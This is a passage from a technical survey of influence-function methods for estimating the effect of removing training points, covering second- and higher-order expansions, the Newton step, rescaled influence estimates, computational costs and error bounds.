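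Correlation also ignores scale. The factor 1/(1 − p) is the same for all groups of one size, so it cannot raise the correlation among them, and the gains in the table must come from differences in curvature between groups. These gains show that the second-order term orders and spaces groups of equal size better, but they don't show that its estimates have the right magnitude. Koh and colleagues found very high correlations for plain influence, but they pooled groups of many sizes and types, which is an easier test because larger groups usually have larger effects.

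Basu and colleagues also tried a small neural network, where neither estimate tracked retraining well.

### The higher-order infinitesimal jackknife

Basu and colleagues drop the third derivative because they assume it is small, and they take their classification results as evidence that this assumption roughly holds. Giordano and colleagues keep it and continue the expansion to any order. They call the result the higher-order infinitesimal jackknife, named after Jaeckel's first-order version.

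Each new order comes from differentiating the zero-gradient equation once more. The third derivative of θ(t) at t = 0 solves

Hθ‴ = 3H_Tθ″ + 3∇³ℓ_T[θ′, θ′] − 3∇³L[θ′, θ″] − ∇⁴L[θ′, θ′, θ′].

The only derivatives of θ on the right-hand side are θ′ and θ″, which the earlier steps have already computed. Giordano and colleagues prove that, at every order, the right-hand side combines derivatives of the loss with lower-order derivatives of θ, and the matrix to invert is the full-data H. One factorization of H can therefore be reused for every order and every set of removed points.

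For the point labeled 0 in the logistic example, the first three orders give 0.545, 0.769 and 0.875, compared with 0.993 from retraining. The geometric series cannot exceed the Newton step's value of 0.612.

The two series can also agree at first and separate later. In the ten-point logistic regression with only a constant term, the third derivative of the total loss is zero at θ̂ = 0. Removing four of the five points labeled 1 gives these estimates:

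| Order | Geometric series | Higher-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −1.29 |
| Limit | −1.33 (Newton step) | −1.61 (retraining) |

The full expansion converges to the right limit, but more slowly than the geometric series. Each of its terms is eventually about 0.8 times the size of the previous one, compared with 0.4 times for the geometric series.

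The jackknife allows any set of weights, including weights that keep the same sum. With those weights, its second-order version is the estimate of Basu and colleagues plus the third-derivative term. Basu and colleagues describe the two methods as marginally different, citing the weights and how the methods are derived. But when the parameters move far, the third-derivative term missing from their estimate can matter much more than either of those differences.

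#### Error orders

The error bound uses a quantity δ, which limits how much the change in weights can alter the average gradient, or any of the higher derivatives the expansion uses, near the solution. Giordano and colleagues prove that the order-m estimate has an error of order δ^(m+1) as δ shrinks. They assume a strongly convex loss near the solution, m + 2 continuous derivatives of each point's loss, and a change in weights small enough to keep the Hessian safely invertible.

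For removing one point, the size of δ depends on how extreme single points can be:

| Assumption about the data | Points covered | Error of the order-m estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives bounded across all points | Every point | n^−(m+1) |
| Independent draws, derivatives bounded for each point separately | A fixed number chosen at random | n^−(m+1), with high probability |
| Independent draws, finite second moments | Every point | n^−(m+1)/2 |

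The last row is weaker because the most extreme of n points may become more extreme as n grows. If the removed set is a fixed fraction of the data, δ generally does not shrink with n, so the theorem does not guarantee that the error disappears. Giordano and colleagues ran no numerical experiments. They credit earlier researchers with higher-order expansions for linear models. *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020) applies the same kind of recursion to single removals to estimate the uncertainty of deep learning predictions.

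Wilson and colleagues expand the retained loss instead of its minimizer. They replace the loss with its Taylor polynomial of order m, add a penalty on large parameter changes, and minimize the result. Cross-validation with these estimates is within order 1/n^m of the exact version. A third-order polynomial therefore has the same error order as the second-order jackknife has when derivatives are bounded. However, it requires a small optimization for each removed point, while the jackknife only requires solving linear systems.

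### Why pairs end additivity

The H_T term is a double sum, because both the curvature and the influence are sums over the removed points:

H⁻¹H_T·IF_T = Σ_{i∈T} Σ_{j∈T} H⁻¹H_i·IF_j.

For the two large points, this sum has four parts of 0.3 × (−0.12) = −0.036 each. The two with i = j each involve only one point, so they are additive. Adding them to the influence multiplies each point's effect by 1 + h_i, the first two terms of the series for the leverage correction 1/(1 − h_i). The other two parts appear only when both points are removed. The second-order estimate is −0.156 for removing either point alone and −0.384 for removing both. These two parts account for the −0.072 difference between −0.384 and the sum of the single-point estimates, −0.312.

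The third-derivative term is also quadratic in IF_T, so it contains a part for every pair of removed points. With these terms, finding the most influential group requires quadratic optimization instead of a sort. The coefficients in Basu and colleagues' estimate also change with p, which is a second reason it is non-additive.

### The curvature of the evaluation function

Basu and colleagues expand the parameters to second order but replace the test loss with its linear approximation. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) rederives a second-order group influence and makes the same choice, on the ground that the parameter change usually captures the dominant second-order effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, do the reverse. They keep the first-order parameter change and expand the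 evaluation function f:

∇fᵀIF_T + ½·IF_Tᵀ(∇²f)IF_T.

The second part is again a sum over pairs, but its interactions come from the curvature of f, not of the training loss. It is zero when f is linear, so it cannot improve the estimated slope in the fourteen-point example.

A complete second-order expansion of f needs both corrections, and using only one can make the estimate worse. The table shows the change in loss at two test points when the large pair leaves:

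| Estimate | Test point (1, 1) | Test point (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.144 | 0.096 |
| Basu and colleagues | −0.258 | 0.172 |
| Heo and colleagues | −0.115 | 0.125 |
| Both corrections, plain weights | −0.202 | 0.182 |
| Retraining | −0.180 | 0.420 |

At (1, 1), where the loss falls, the two omissions in the influence estimate partly cancel, and either correction alone increases the error. At (1, 2), where the loss rises, both corrections reduce it.

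For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the interaction between points i and j is

(ŷ_i − y_i)(ŷ_j − y_j)·x_iᵀMx_j, where M = H⁻¹(∇²f)H⁻¹.

If the two points have similar features, so that x_iᵀMx_j is positive, the interaction is positive when their labels agree and negative when they differ. Removing two similar points with the same label therefore raises the test loss by more than the sum of the separate estimates, or lowers it by less.

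Heo and colleagues tested the estimates on six pairings of data set and model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, with groups of similar points. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six, exceeding plain influence by up to 0.67. Adding Basu and colleagues' term to plain influence gave unstable results, and adding it to Heo and colleagues' estimate changed little or lowered the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute the instability to non-convex training, where the solution may not change smoothly with the weights. That explanation does not apply to logistic regression, so the results do not overturn the gains that Basu and colleagues found there.

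## What each estimate costs to compute

In a generalized linear model, the influence function and RIF use the same Hessian inverse, but computing it is often the smaller part of the work. The remaining work depends on the number of evaluation functions and removed sets, and on whether the Hessian fits in memory.

### With a factored Hessian

The counts below are of multiplications, and include only the largest terms. They are for a generalized linear model with more data points than parameters and Hessian H = XᵀBX + λI, where the rows of X are the feature vectors and B is the diagonal matrix of curvature weights b_i.

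Building H takes nd²/2, since H is symmetric and only half of it has to be computed. The Cholesky factorization H = RᵀR, where R is upper triangular, takes d³/6 and makes it unnecessary to invert H explicitly. Solving a linear system in H then means solving two triangular systems, which takes d².

Computing the influence of all n points on a fixed, linearized evaluation function f requires only one linear solve, for H⁻¹∇f. The inner products a_i = x_iᵀH⁻¹∇f then take on the order of nd operations, and the influence of point i is s_i·a_i.

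Each leverage, however, needs its own triangular solve, Rᵀw_i = x_i. The squared length of w_i equals x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i, so h_i = b_i‖w_i‖². This takes d²/2 multiply-adds for each point and nd²/2 for all of them, as many as building H.

The vectors w_i also give the interactions, because x_iᵀH⁻¹x_j = w_i·w_j. Computing the matrix K in the Newton step for k removed points therefore takes k²d/2 multiplications. Solving the k × k system for the updated loss derivatives u_i takes another k³/6, and the estimated change in f is the sum of a_i·u_i. A second-order estimate without third derivatives doesn't require solving this system and takes about 2kd multiplications.

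| Estimate | Setup | New evaluation function | New set of k points | Memory beyond the data | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | nd²/2 + d³/6 | d² + nd | k additions | d² | Yes |
| RIF | nd² + d³/6 | d² + nd | k additions | d² + n | Yes |
| DRIF | nd² + d³/6 | d² + nd | k additions, one multiplication | d² + n | Only for fixed k |
| Second-order | nd² + d³/6 | d² + nd | 2kd | d² + nd | No |
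| Newton step | nd² + d³/6 | d² + nd | k²d/2 + k³/6 | d² + nd | No |
| Retraining | None | Evaluate f on each retrained model | nd²/2 + d³/6 per iteration | d² | No |

The last row assumes retraining by Newton's method, which builds and factors a new Hessian at every iteration. If the original training also used Newton's method, its last iteration has already done nearly all the setup for the influence function.

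Suppose that n = 10,000, d = 2,000 and k = 100, which is close to the size of the cat and dog classifier, and that retraining takes five iterations.

| Estimate | Setup | New evaluation function | New set of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 21 billion | 24 million | 100 |
| RIF and DRIF | 41 billion | 24 million | About 100 |
| Second-order | 41 billion | 24 million | 0.4 million |
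| Newton step | 41 billion | 24 million | 10 million |
| Retraining | None | Evaluate f | 107 billion |

Factoring H takes only 1.3 billion of the setup operations. Computing the leverages adds another 20 billion, so RIF takes about twice as long to set up as the influence function for a single evaluation function. After that, the two methods take the same time for each additional evaluation function and each set.

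The table omits the third-derivative term of the full second-order expansion. This term sums over all n points, not just the removed ones, so computing it for each new set takes about d² + nd multiplications, or 24 million here. For a set of 100 points, that is more than the Newton step takes.

### Where the overhead is negligible

Rubinstein and Hopkins report that RIF added negligible running time in all their experiments. The experiments used logistic regressions with at most 40,000 points and 3,294 parameters, so the largest Hessian took less than 100 megabytes. They also retrained the model for every set they tested, which takes far longer than computing the leverages.

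The overhead is also negligible if the user wants the influence of every point on all the parameters rather than on one number. That requires computing the vector H⁻¹x_i for every point, which takes 40 billion multiplications in the example. Each leverage then takes one more inner product, and these inner products add 20 million multiplications in total, or 0.05 percent.

With a single evaluation function, RIF doubles the setup time, which hardly matters when setup takes seconds. The claim that RIF adds little computation fails for models whose Hessian is too large to factor. Rubinstein and Hopkins limit the claim to generalized linear models and other models where each point adds a low-rank term to the Hessian, and they acknowledge that inverting the Hessian can be infeasible for very large models.

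### A Newton step without a new inversion

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) explain that people rarely use the Newton step at scale because each new set requires an updated Hessian inverse. In a generalized linear model, the k × k system makes this much less of an obstacle. For the 100 points in the example, it takes 10 million multiplications, a quarter of the number needed to compute the gradient of the training loss once.

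The direct alternative is to subtract the removed points' curvature from H and factor the result. This takes kd²/2 + d³/6 multiplications, or 1.5 billion. The formula for the k × k system is the same with k and d swapped, so that system is faster exactly when k is less than d. If there isn't enough memory to store all the w_i, recomputing them for each set adds kd²/2 multiplications, and the k × k system is then faster only when k is below about half of d.

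For small sets, the main drawback of the Newton step is that it isn't additive. In the example, checking all 50 million pairs takes about 100 billion multiplications, roughly as many as retraining once, but there are 167 billion triples. An additive estimate only requires sorting the points by their individual estimates.

The Woodbury identity extends the shortcut to models where each point adds curvature in several directions. A softmax classifier with ten classes has ten scores per point, so removing k points requires solving a linear system of size 10k. The model for the handwritten digits has 7,840 parameters, so this system is smaller than the Hessian only when removing fewer than 784 images, or 1.4 percent of the training set. Koh and colleagues skipped the Newton step on these data, and the shortcut would have helped them only with their smallest groups.

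### More parameters than points

When d exceeds n, H is invertible only with a penalty, and an n × n matrix can replace it. Let A be the matrix whose rows are √b_i·x_i, so that H = AᵀA + λI, and define

M = (AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The matrix of leverages and cross-leverages is AH⁻¹Aᵀ. Multiplying out shows that it equals I − λM. Its diagonal gives

1 − h_i = λ·M_ii,

so the correction factors come directly from the diagonal of M. The Newton step for a set T uses the k × k block of λM that belongs to T, and solving that system takes only k³/6. Solves in H also need nothing larger than M, because H⁻¹v = (v − AᵀMAv)/λ.

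With 1,000 points and 100,000 features, building AAᵀ takes 50 billion multiplications and inverting the n × n matrix takes another 0.5 billion. M has a million entries, which fit in 8 megabytes. H would take 80 gigabytes, and factoring it would take about 170 trillion multiplications. Rescaling adds almost no computation here, since every leverage can be obtained from the same inverse.

### With Hessian-vector products only

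If n and d are both large, both matrices may be too large to fit in memory. The Hessian of a model with a million parameters takes 8 terabytes. But multiplying H by a vector v doesn't require storing H. In a generalized linear model, one computes Xv, multiplies each entry by its b_i, multiplies the result by Xᵀ and adds λv, which takes about 2·n·d multiplications. The conjugate gradient method solves Hu = g using only such products, by minimizing the quadratic ½uᵀHu − gᵀu one direction at a time.

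The number of products a solve takes depends on the condition number κ. *Influence Diagnostics under Self-concordance* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines κ as the largest possible curvature of any single point's loss, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the average Hessian. Conjugate gradients need on the order of √κ iterations, times the logarithm of the desired accuracy, and each iteration goes through all n points. A weak penalty raises the leverages and can make κ very large, so solves tend to be slowest where rescaling matters most.

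This changes which estimates are expensive. The table counts linear solves for a fixed evaluation function.

| Estimate | First set of k points | Each further set |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1 | 0 |
| RIF and DRIF | 1 + k | Up to k, or 0 once all n leverages are known |
| Second-order | 2 | 1 |
| Newton step | 1 | 1 |

For one set of removed points, the Newton step needs only one solve, because conjugate gradients can work directly on the retained points' Hessian. RIF needs a separate solve for the leverage of every removed point, so for a few large sets it takes more computation than the Newton step it approximates. RIF saves computation only when there are many sets to estimate or when the user needs a ranking of all the points.

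Computing every leverage exactly takes n solves. In the earlier example, a solve with 100 iterations takes 4 billion multiplications, so 10,000 solves take 40 trillion, about a thousand times as many as the whole RIF setup with a factored Hessian. Factoring is faster for more than about five solves, even when no leverages are computed.

Basu and colleagues say their second-order estimate requires one extra Hessian-vector product. This is right if H⁻¹∇f and H⁻¹g_T are already available. But for a fixed f, the influence function needs only H⁻¹∇f, while the second-order estimate also needs a new H⁻¹g_T for each set.

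Stochastic methods can shorten each solve by using a few points at a time. In the comparison by Fisher and colleagues, conjugate gradients need about n√κ products with single points' Hessians, and SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient) needs about n + κ, each times a logarithm. If n and κ are both 10,000, conjugate gradients need about a million products and SVRG about 20,000, before the logarithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent slows down much more as the required accuracy rises. Fisher and colleagues argue that this slowdown hardly matters, because sampling error outweighs the solver's error. But they are estimating a point's influence in the whole population. A leave-out effect concerns one particular data set, so it has no sampling error to outweigh the error from a rough solve.

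### Approximating the leverages

Random sketches can replace the n separate solves with an approximation. Drineas, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues (2011), in *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage*, estimate all n leverages in time of order nd·log n, instead of nd², when n is much larger than d. Their method applies to the matrix A, with the d rows of √λ·I added below it if there is a penalty. It has three steps:

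1. Multiply A on the left by a random matrix, which mixes its many rows into fewer while nearly preserving AᵀA.
2. Factor this smaller matrix to get an approximate R.
3. Multiply R⁻¹ on the right by a narrow random matrix, multiply A by the result, and take the squared length of each row.

The third step uses a narrow matrix because computing all of AR⁻¹ would again take order nd² operations. *A Statistical Perspective on Algorithmic Leveraging* (2013) reports experiments in which enlarging the first sketch slowed the computation and hardly improved accuracy. Enlarging the second sketch made the results much more accurate and added little running time.

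The first sketch needs many more points than parameters. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives its size as about d·log(d)/ε rows, where ε is the allowed relative error. For d = 2,000, d·log d alone is about 15,000, more than the 10,000 points in the example. The sketch therefore saves the most time when d/n is small. Most leverages are then small too, so its main use is to find the few outliers that need rescaling.

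*Low Rank Approximation and Regression in Input Sparsity Time* (2012) gives a faster method for approximating leverages when the data are sparse. Its running time grows with the number of nonzero feature values plus a polynomial in the matrix's rank. The Enron word counts are sparse, but 3,294 features are too many for the method to save time on 4,137 emails. The cube of 3,294 is 36 billion, which is more than the 22 billion multiplications needed to compute the leverages exactly.

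Factoring H for the influence function already gives the exact R, so the first sketch is unnecessary and the narrow random matrix can be used with that R. If the matrix has r columns of Gaussian random numbers, the relative error of each leverage is typically √(2/r). For r = 200, that is 10 percent, and the computation takes about 4 billion multiplications instead of 20 billion.

The same idea works with Hessian-vector products. If z is a random vector with one entry per row of A (including the added rows), computing AH⁻¹Aᵀz takes one solve. The square of the result's ith entry equals h_i on average, so averaging these squares over 200 random vectors again gives the leverages to within about 10 percent, with 200 solves instead of 10,000.

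A 10 percent error in the estimated leverage h matters more when the leverage is high. At h = 0.2, it changes the correction factor 1/(1 − h) by about 2.5 percent. At h = 0.9, the true factor is 10, but an estimate of 0.81 gives 5.3 and an estimate of 0.99 gives 100. A sensible procedure is to sketch all the leverages and then compute the highest ones exactly.

### The Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian

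In a model that is not linear in its parameters, such as a neural network, even Hessian-vector products take a lot of computation. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, replace the Hessian with an approximation to the Fisher information matrix. They published a later version as *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix* (2026), but the experiments described here are from the 2024 preprint.

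For each training input, they multiply the gradient of the loss by its own transpose and average over the labels that the model itself predicts, instead of using the observed label. In the notation used earlier for softmax classifiers, the sum over points is

F = Σ_i J_iᵀA_iJ_i,

where J_i contains the derivatives of the point's scores and A_i is the curvature of the loss in those scores. The Hessian has an additional part, which multiplies each point's residuals by the second derivatives of its scores. This part is zero when the scores are linear in the parameters, so in linear, logistic and softmax regression F equals H and the substitution changes nothing.

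For other models, Lev and Wilson calculate that multiplying a vector by F takes about as much work as three evaluations of the model, compared with four for the Hessian. F also has no negative eigenvalues, whereas a network's Hessian often has some. Negative eigenvalues are a problem for LiSSA, the iterative solver in their experiments. It repeats v ← g + (I − σH)v for a small σ, so any component of v along a direction of negative curvature grows at every step.

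Lev and Wilson compared the Fisher and Hessian versions on census records, using a two-layer network with 30,000 hidden units to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They estimated the test loss by approximating the removal of 6,000 random training points, about a fifth of the data, and averaging five such estimates. The Fisher version took about half as long as the Hessian version, a larger reduction than expected from the operation count. Its estimates followed the trend of the test loss, while the Hessian version's did not converge to reasonable values. The test was a hard case for the Hessian version, because Lev and Wilson chose a very wide network with almost no penalty, expecting its Hessian to be ill-conditioned.

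In a second test, on images of planes and cars, both versions identified the same most influential training images for 30 test images. Their scores differed by less than 20 percent of the largest score. This shows that F is a reasonable substitute for H, but not that either version predicts the result of retraining.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that every point's loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks. For a single removal, the error bound has terms of order 1/n² and one of order 1/n proportional to the average training residual. Removing one point typically has an effect of order 1/n, so the bound is informative only if the model fits its training data closely.

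The estimator also doesn't correct the underestimation that the Newton step and rescaling address, because F still includes the curvature of the removed points, about a fifth of the total in the census test. Subtracting their terms J_iᵀA_iJ_i from F would give an approximate Newton step, but each new set of removed points would then need its own solve.

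## How the errors grow with sample size, dimension and removals

Computing leverages, or solving a new system for each set, is worthwhile only if it removes enough error. Retraining measures the error for one set at a time, but an error bound covers every set and shows how the error grows with n, d and k. The bounds published by 2020 were too loose to explain why the Newton step is more accurate than the influence function.

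### Where the cube of the curvature comes from

Koh and colleagues prove that the Newton step's error in an evaluation function f is at most

n·k²·C_f·C_H·C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³.

Here C_ℓ is the length of the largest single-point gradient at θ̂, C_H limits how fast one point's Hessian changes as the parameters move, and C_f limits how fast f changes. The denominator adds the penalty λ to σ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the unpenalized Hessian. The proof has three steps:

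1. The Newton step solves a linear system in the Hessian, so its length is at most k·C_ℓ divided by the curvature.
2. If the Hessian stayed constant, the retained loss would have zero gradient at the end of the step. Because the Hessian changes, a gradient remains, of at most n·C_H/2 times the squared length of the step. Squaring the length brings in the curvature twice.
3. Dividing the remaining gradient by the curvature once more limits the distance to the retrained model.

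The last division requires a lower bound on the retained loss's curvature everywhere between the Newton estimate and the retrained model. Koh and colleagues use σ_min + λ, but this is the curvature of the full loss at θ̂. Removing points lowers the curvature, and moving the parameters can lower it further. Only the penalty's contribution, λ, is certain to remain, so the bound that always holds has λ³ in the denominator.

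Giordano and colleagues bound the error of the influence function directly. They assume that the inverse Hessian of the average loss is at most a constant C_op throughout the parameter domain. If removal changes the average gradient and Hessian by at most δ, and δ is small enough, the error is at most 2·C_op²·C_IJ·δ². The factor C_IJ also contains C_op unless the loss is quadratic. Their result has the advantage of allowing individual gradients to grow without limit as data accumulate, as long as their mean square stays bounded. Their later work on higher-order expansions separates the sources of the error. The terms for curvature that changes as the parameters move contain three factors of C_op, while the term for curvature lost with the removed points contains two.

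Wilson and colleagues show that, for a single removal, the Newton step misses the retrained parameters by at most κ‖g_i‖²/(c²n²). Here c is a lower bound on the curvature of the average retained loss, and κ is the Hessian's rate of change relative to the curvature. With d features of ordinary size, ‖g_i‖² is about d, so the bound is of order d/n² if c and κ are constant. This is the correct order for a well-behaved logistic regression. The older bounds therefore fail mainly because nobody knows the curvature constant and because they grow too fast with k.

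### Curvature in an unknown region

The ten-point logistic regression with only a constant term shows how much the curvature constant matters. When two of the five points labeled 1 leave, the Newton step gives −0.500 and retraining gives −0.511, an error of 0.011. The older argument guarantees an error of at most ½·C_Lip·(k·C_ℓ)²/c³, where C_Lip is the fastest rate of change of the retained Hessian and c is now the retained loss's smallest curvature. Both depend on how large a range of θ one has to consider:

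| Range of θ | Smallest retained curvature | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1.57 | 0.093 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.36 | 8.2 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.00036 | 8 billion |

The bound goes from reasonable at the narrowest range to useless at the widest, even though the data, the Newton step and the true error stay the same. Each point's curvature weight ŷ(1 − ŷ) falls exponentially as its prediction becomes more extreme, so there is no bound without a penalty or a limit on θ.

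Some analyses need curvature only in a smaller region. As Rubinstein and Hopkins point out, Rahnama Rad and Maleki assume it only between θ̂ and the retrained model, and Wilson and colleagues only in a ball around the retrained model. But the Newton step is supposed to estimate the retrained model. Without knowing where that model is, one cannot check the assumption on the smaller region and must require curvature over the whole domain.

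### Why 1/λ³ says little in practice

An L2 penalty solves the problem in principle because it adds curvature λ everywhere, but in practice λ is usually far too small. For the CDR data of Koh and colleagues, cross-validation gave a penalty of about 2.4 for 24,177 training points, so the factor n/λ³ in the bound is about 1,700 before multiplying by k² and the other constants. Koh and colleagues still state several results "up to O(1/λ³) terms".

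More data can even make the guarantee worse. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite a classical result that the penalty with the lowest test error is of order d, when one adds it to the Hessian of the summed loss as here. The curvature from the data, by contrast, grows with n. For features of ordinary size, C_ℓ² is about d, so the bound becomes

n·k²·d/λ³ ≈ k²·n/d².

With a million training points, 100 parameters and four removals, this bound is 1,600, while the model's parameter vector has a length of about 1. If the penalty instead grew in proportion to n, the bound would be of order k²d/n², which is only k times too large for random sets. The cubic dependence on λ is therefore harmless under strong regularization, where the influence function already works well, but it makes the bound useless under the weak regularization that people normally use.

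### A bound around the Newton estimate

In the paper that they posted in December 2025 and revised for ICML 2026, Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid this problem by placing their assumptions around the Newton estimate, whose position is known. In the simplest version, with ordinary distances, they assume the following:

- Within a distance r of the Newton estimate, the retained loss has curvature of at least 1/C_op in every direction.
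- Let Δ be the Newton step. At every point on the line from θ̂ to the Newton estimate, the change in the retained Hessian since θ̂, multiplied by Δ, has length at most C_h.
- The product C_h·C_op is less than r.

The theorem then guarantees that the retained loss has a local minimum within C_h·C_op of the Newton estimate. If that loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model. Otherwise, an optimizer may find a different minimum.

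The proof begins with the gradient of the retained loss at the Newton estimate. This gradient would be zero if the Hessian were constant, so it equals the average, along the Newton step, of the change in the Hessian multiplied by Δ. Its length is at most C_h.

The proof then shows that a minimum must lie nearby. In any direction from the Newton estimate, the loss initially falls at a rate of at most C_h, and the curvature raises the slope by at least 1/C_op per unit of distance. Beyond a distance of C_h·C_op the loss must therefore be rising, so the lowest point in the ball of radius r cannot lie farther out than that. Since this distance is less than r, the lowest point is strictly inside the ball, which makes it a local minimum. A larger r makes the third assumption easier to meet but may raise C_op, because the curvature bound must then hold over a larger ball.

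In the ten-point example, the retained curvature falls from 2.00 to 1.88 along the Newton step of −0.5, so C_h = 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.060. Within r = 0.05 of the Newton estimate, the curvature is at least 1.856, so C_op = 0.539. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.032, about three times the true error, regardless of the loss at θ = 10.

The second assumption is also weaker than its predecessors, because it limits only how much the Hessian's effect on one vector, Δ, can change. Earlier analyses limited the change in every direction at once, except for that of Giordano and colleagues, which used a norm over all d² entries of the Hessian and therefore has bounds that grow quickly with d. Rubinstein and Hopkins also allow distances weighted by any positive-definite matrix, such as the Hessian, so the ball can be wider in directions where the loss is flat.

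### Rates for logistic regression

To find out how large C_h and C_op are, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyze an unpenalized logistic regression with independent standard Gaussian features. The best parameters for the underlying distribution have a length of order 1, but the labels need not follow a logistic model. They assume that k and d are both far below √n. The table gives the resulting distances between parameter vectors, each to be divided by n², without constants and logarithms:

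| Distance | Average over random sets | Largest over all sets of size k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retraining | kd | kd + k² |
| Influence function to Newton step | k^(3/2)·d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)·d^(3/2) | k² + k^(1/2)·d^(3/2) |

The rates for random sets follow from the length of the Newton step. Each gradient has length about √d, and k gradients in random directions sum to a vector of length about √(kd). Dividing by the curvature, which is of order n, gives a step of length about √(kd)/n. The Newton step's error is proportional to the square of this length, so it is of order kd/n².

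The influence function leaves out the removed share of the curvature, about k/n, and each point's own leverage, about d/n. Multiplying the step by each of these fractions gives the two terms in the table. The gap between the influence function and the Newton step is therefore about (k + d)/n of the step, while the Newton step's error is about √(kd)/n of the step.

An adversary can choose points whose gradients all have a component of order 1 in the same direction, so the norm of the summed gradient grows to about √(kd) + k. Squaring the longer step adds the k² term to the Newton step's error.

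Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove matching lower bounds, so these rates describe the actual errors, not just upper bounds on them. With Gaussian features, the curvature of a logistic loss shrinks as the parameters grow. The loss on the retained data therefore still slopes downward in the direction of θ̂ at the Newton estimate, by an amount proportional to the squared step. This error has a consistent sign, so it does not average out.

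#### When the Newton step helps most

For a million training points and 100 parameters, the rates give these distances, in units of 10⁻⁹:

| Points removed | Newton error, random | IF–NS gap, random | Ratio | Newton error, worst | IF–NS gap, worst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 5.2 | 0.42 | 2.02 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | 200 | 180 | 0.9 |

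The influence function's error differs from the gap between its estimate and the Newton step's by at most the Newton step's error. When four random points are removed, the influence function's error is therefore about four to six times the Newton step's.

For random sets, the ratio simplifies to √(k/d) + √(d/k), which has its minimum of 2 when k = d. The Newton step therefore helps least when the number of removed points equals the number of parameters. The ratio ignores constants, so the true advantage there could be somewhat larger or smaller.

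In the worst case, the ratio falls toward 1 as k rises above d, because both distances are then of order k²/n². Removing the points moves the parameters so far in one direction that the resulting loss of curvature, which the Newton step does not account for, is comparable to the curvature removed with the points. The rates do not determine which estimate is then closer to retraining, and the largest Newton error and the largest gap may come from different sets of removed points.

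#### Beyond small k and d

For a million points, √n is 1,000, so the theorem covers only k and d well below 1,000. In that range, the influence function misses less than about 0.2 percent of the change for a random set. The theorem explains why the Newton step is more accurate when both estimates are already very good. The experiments in which the influence function missed a large part of the effect had many more parameters relative to the data.

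Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random sets continue to hold until k and d reach a fixed fraction of n. If so, removing 480 random images from the cat-and-dog classifier, which has 9,600 images and 2,048 features, would give an error of roughly 26 percent for the influence function and 10 percent for the Newton step, ignoring constants. In their synthetic test with random removals, the Newton step kept its advantage even though d was twice √n, which supports the conjecture.

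For worst-case sets, they expect an additional Newton error of order k²·d^(3/2)/n³. It would come from a single retained point that has a long feature vector and whose curvature changes unusually fast. An adversary could remove similar points to push the parameters in the direction of that vector. The Newton step would then have a clear advantage only while k is far below both d and n^(2/3).

### Bounds for the rescaled estimates

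RIF and the Newton step both use only derivatives at θ̂, so comparing them requires no assumptions about curvature elsewhere. In 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins bounded the gap between them for convex losses. Their main condition, incoherence, requires different points to interact weakly. In a generalized linear model, it means that the cross-leverage between any two points, weighted by the square roots of their b_i, is at most a small number δ. A second small number, γ, bounds the interaction between one point's Hessian and another's gradient.

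Let C_R be 1/(1 − h) for the point with the highest leverage, let G limit the length of H^(−½)g_i, and let η limit how strongly any point's direction affects f. For every set of at most 1/(2·δ·C_R) points, the gap in the linearized evaluation function is at most

k²·η·(1 + 2C_R)·(γ + C_R·G·δ).

The factor k² reflects the number of pairs whose interactions RIF ignores. In the fourteen-point example, the two large points have a cross-leverage of 0.3 and C_R is 1/0.7, so the theorem covers only sets of at most 1.17 points, which excludes the pair. RIF's estimate for the pair does in fact fall well short of the true change.

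For least squares with Gaussian features, and n larger than d by at least a constant factor, both δ and γ are about √d/n. The gap between RIF and the Newton step is then of order k²·√d/n² times the length of ∇f. Removing the k most influential points has an effect of order k/n times the same length, so the relative error is about k·√d/n. RIF is therefore close to the Newton step when k is far below n/√d.

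This range is much wider than the earlier bounds allow. In the same setting, Rubinstein and Hopkins find that the bound of Giordano and colleagues on the influence function applies only for k up to about n/d², and gives an error of order k²d⁴/n². With a million points and 100 parameters, the older bound applies up to 100 removed points and the RIF bound up to 100,000. Koh and colleagues bound the error matrix D(w) by σ/λ. Under a weak penalty this limit exceeds 1, so their bound on the gap between the influence function and the Newton step allows an error larger than the effect itself.

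RIF can remain accurate beyond the limit n/√d. For the cat and dog classifier, this limit is about 212, but RIF remained accurate for sets of up to 480 images.

The 2026 theorems cover RIF and DRIF in the Gaussian logistic model, again for k and d far below √n. For worst-case sets, Rubinstein and Hopkins show that both estimates lie within order (kd + k²)/n² of the Newton step. The Newton step's error is of the same order, so using either estimate instead increases the error by at most a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic factors.

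For random sets, DRIF lies within order kd/n² of the Newton step, which again matches the Newton step's own error. RIF differs from DRIF by k/(n − k) times the RIF estimate, or about k^(3/2)·d^(1/2)/n². With a million points and 100 parameters, this difference compares with the Newton step's error as follows, in units of 10⁻⁹:

| Random points removed | RIF–DRIF difference | Newton error |
|---|---|---|
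| 4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 80 | 40 |

The second rescaling therefore starts to matter once k exceeds d. The theorem's stated rate for the difference also includes a term kd/n². This term overstates the difference when k is far below d, since the two estimates differ only by the factor n/(n − k). It doesn't affect the comparison, because it never exceeds the order of the Newton step's error.

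### Noise for certified data deletion

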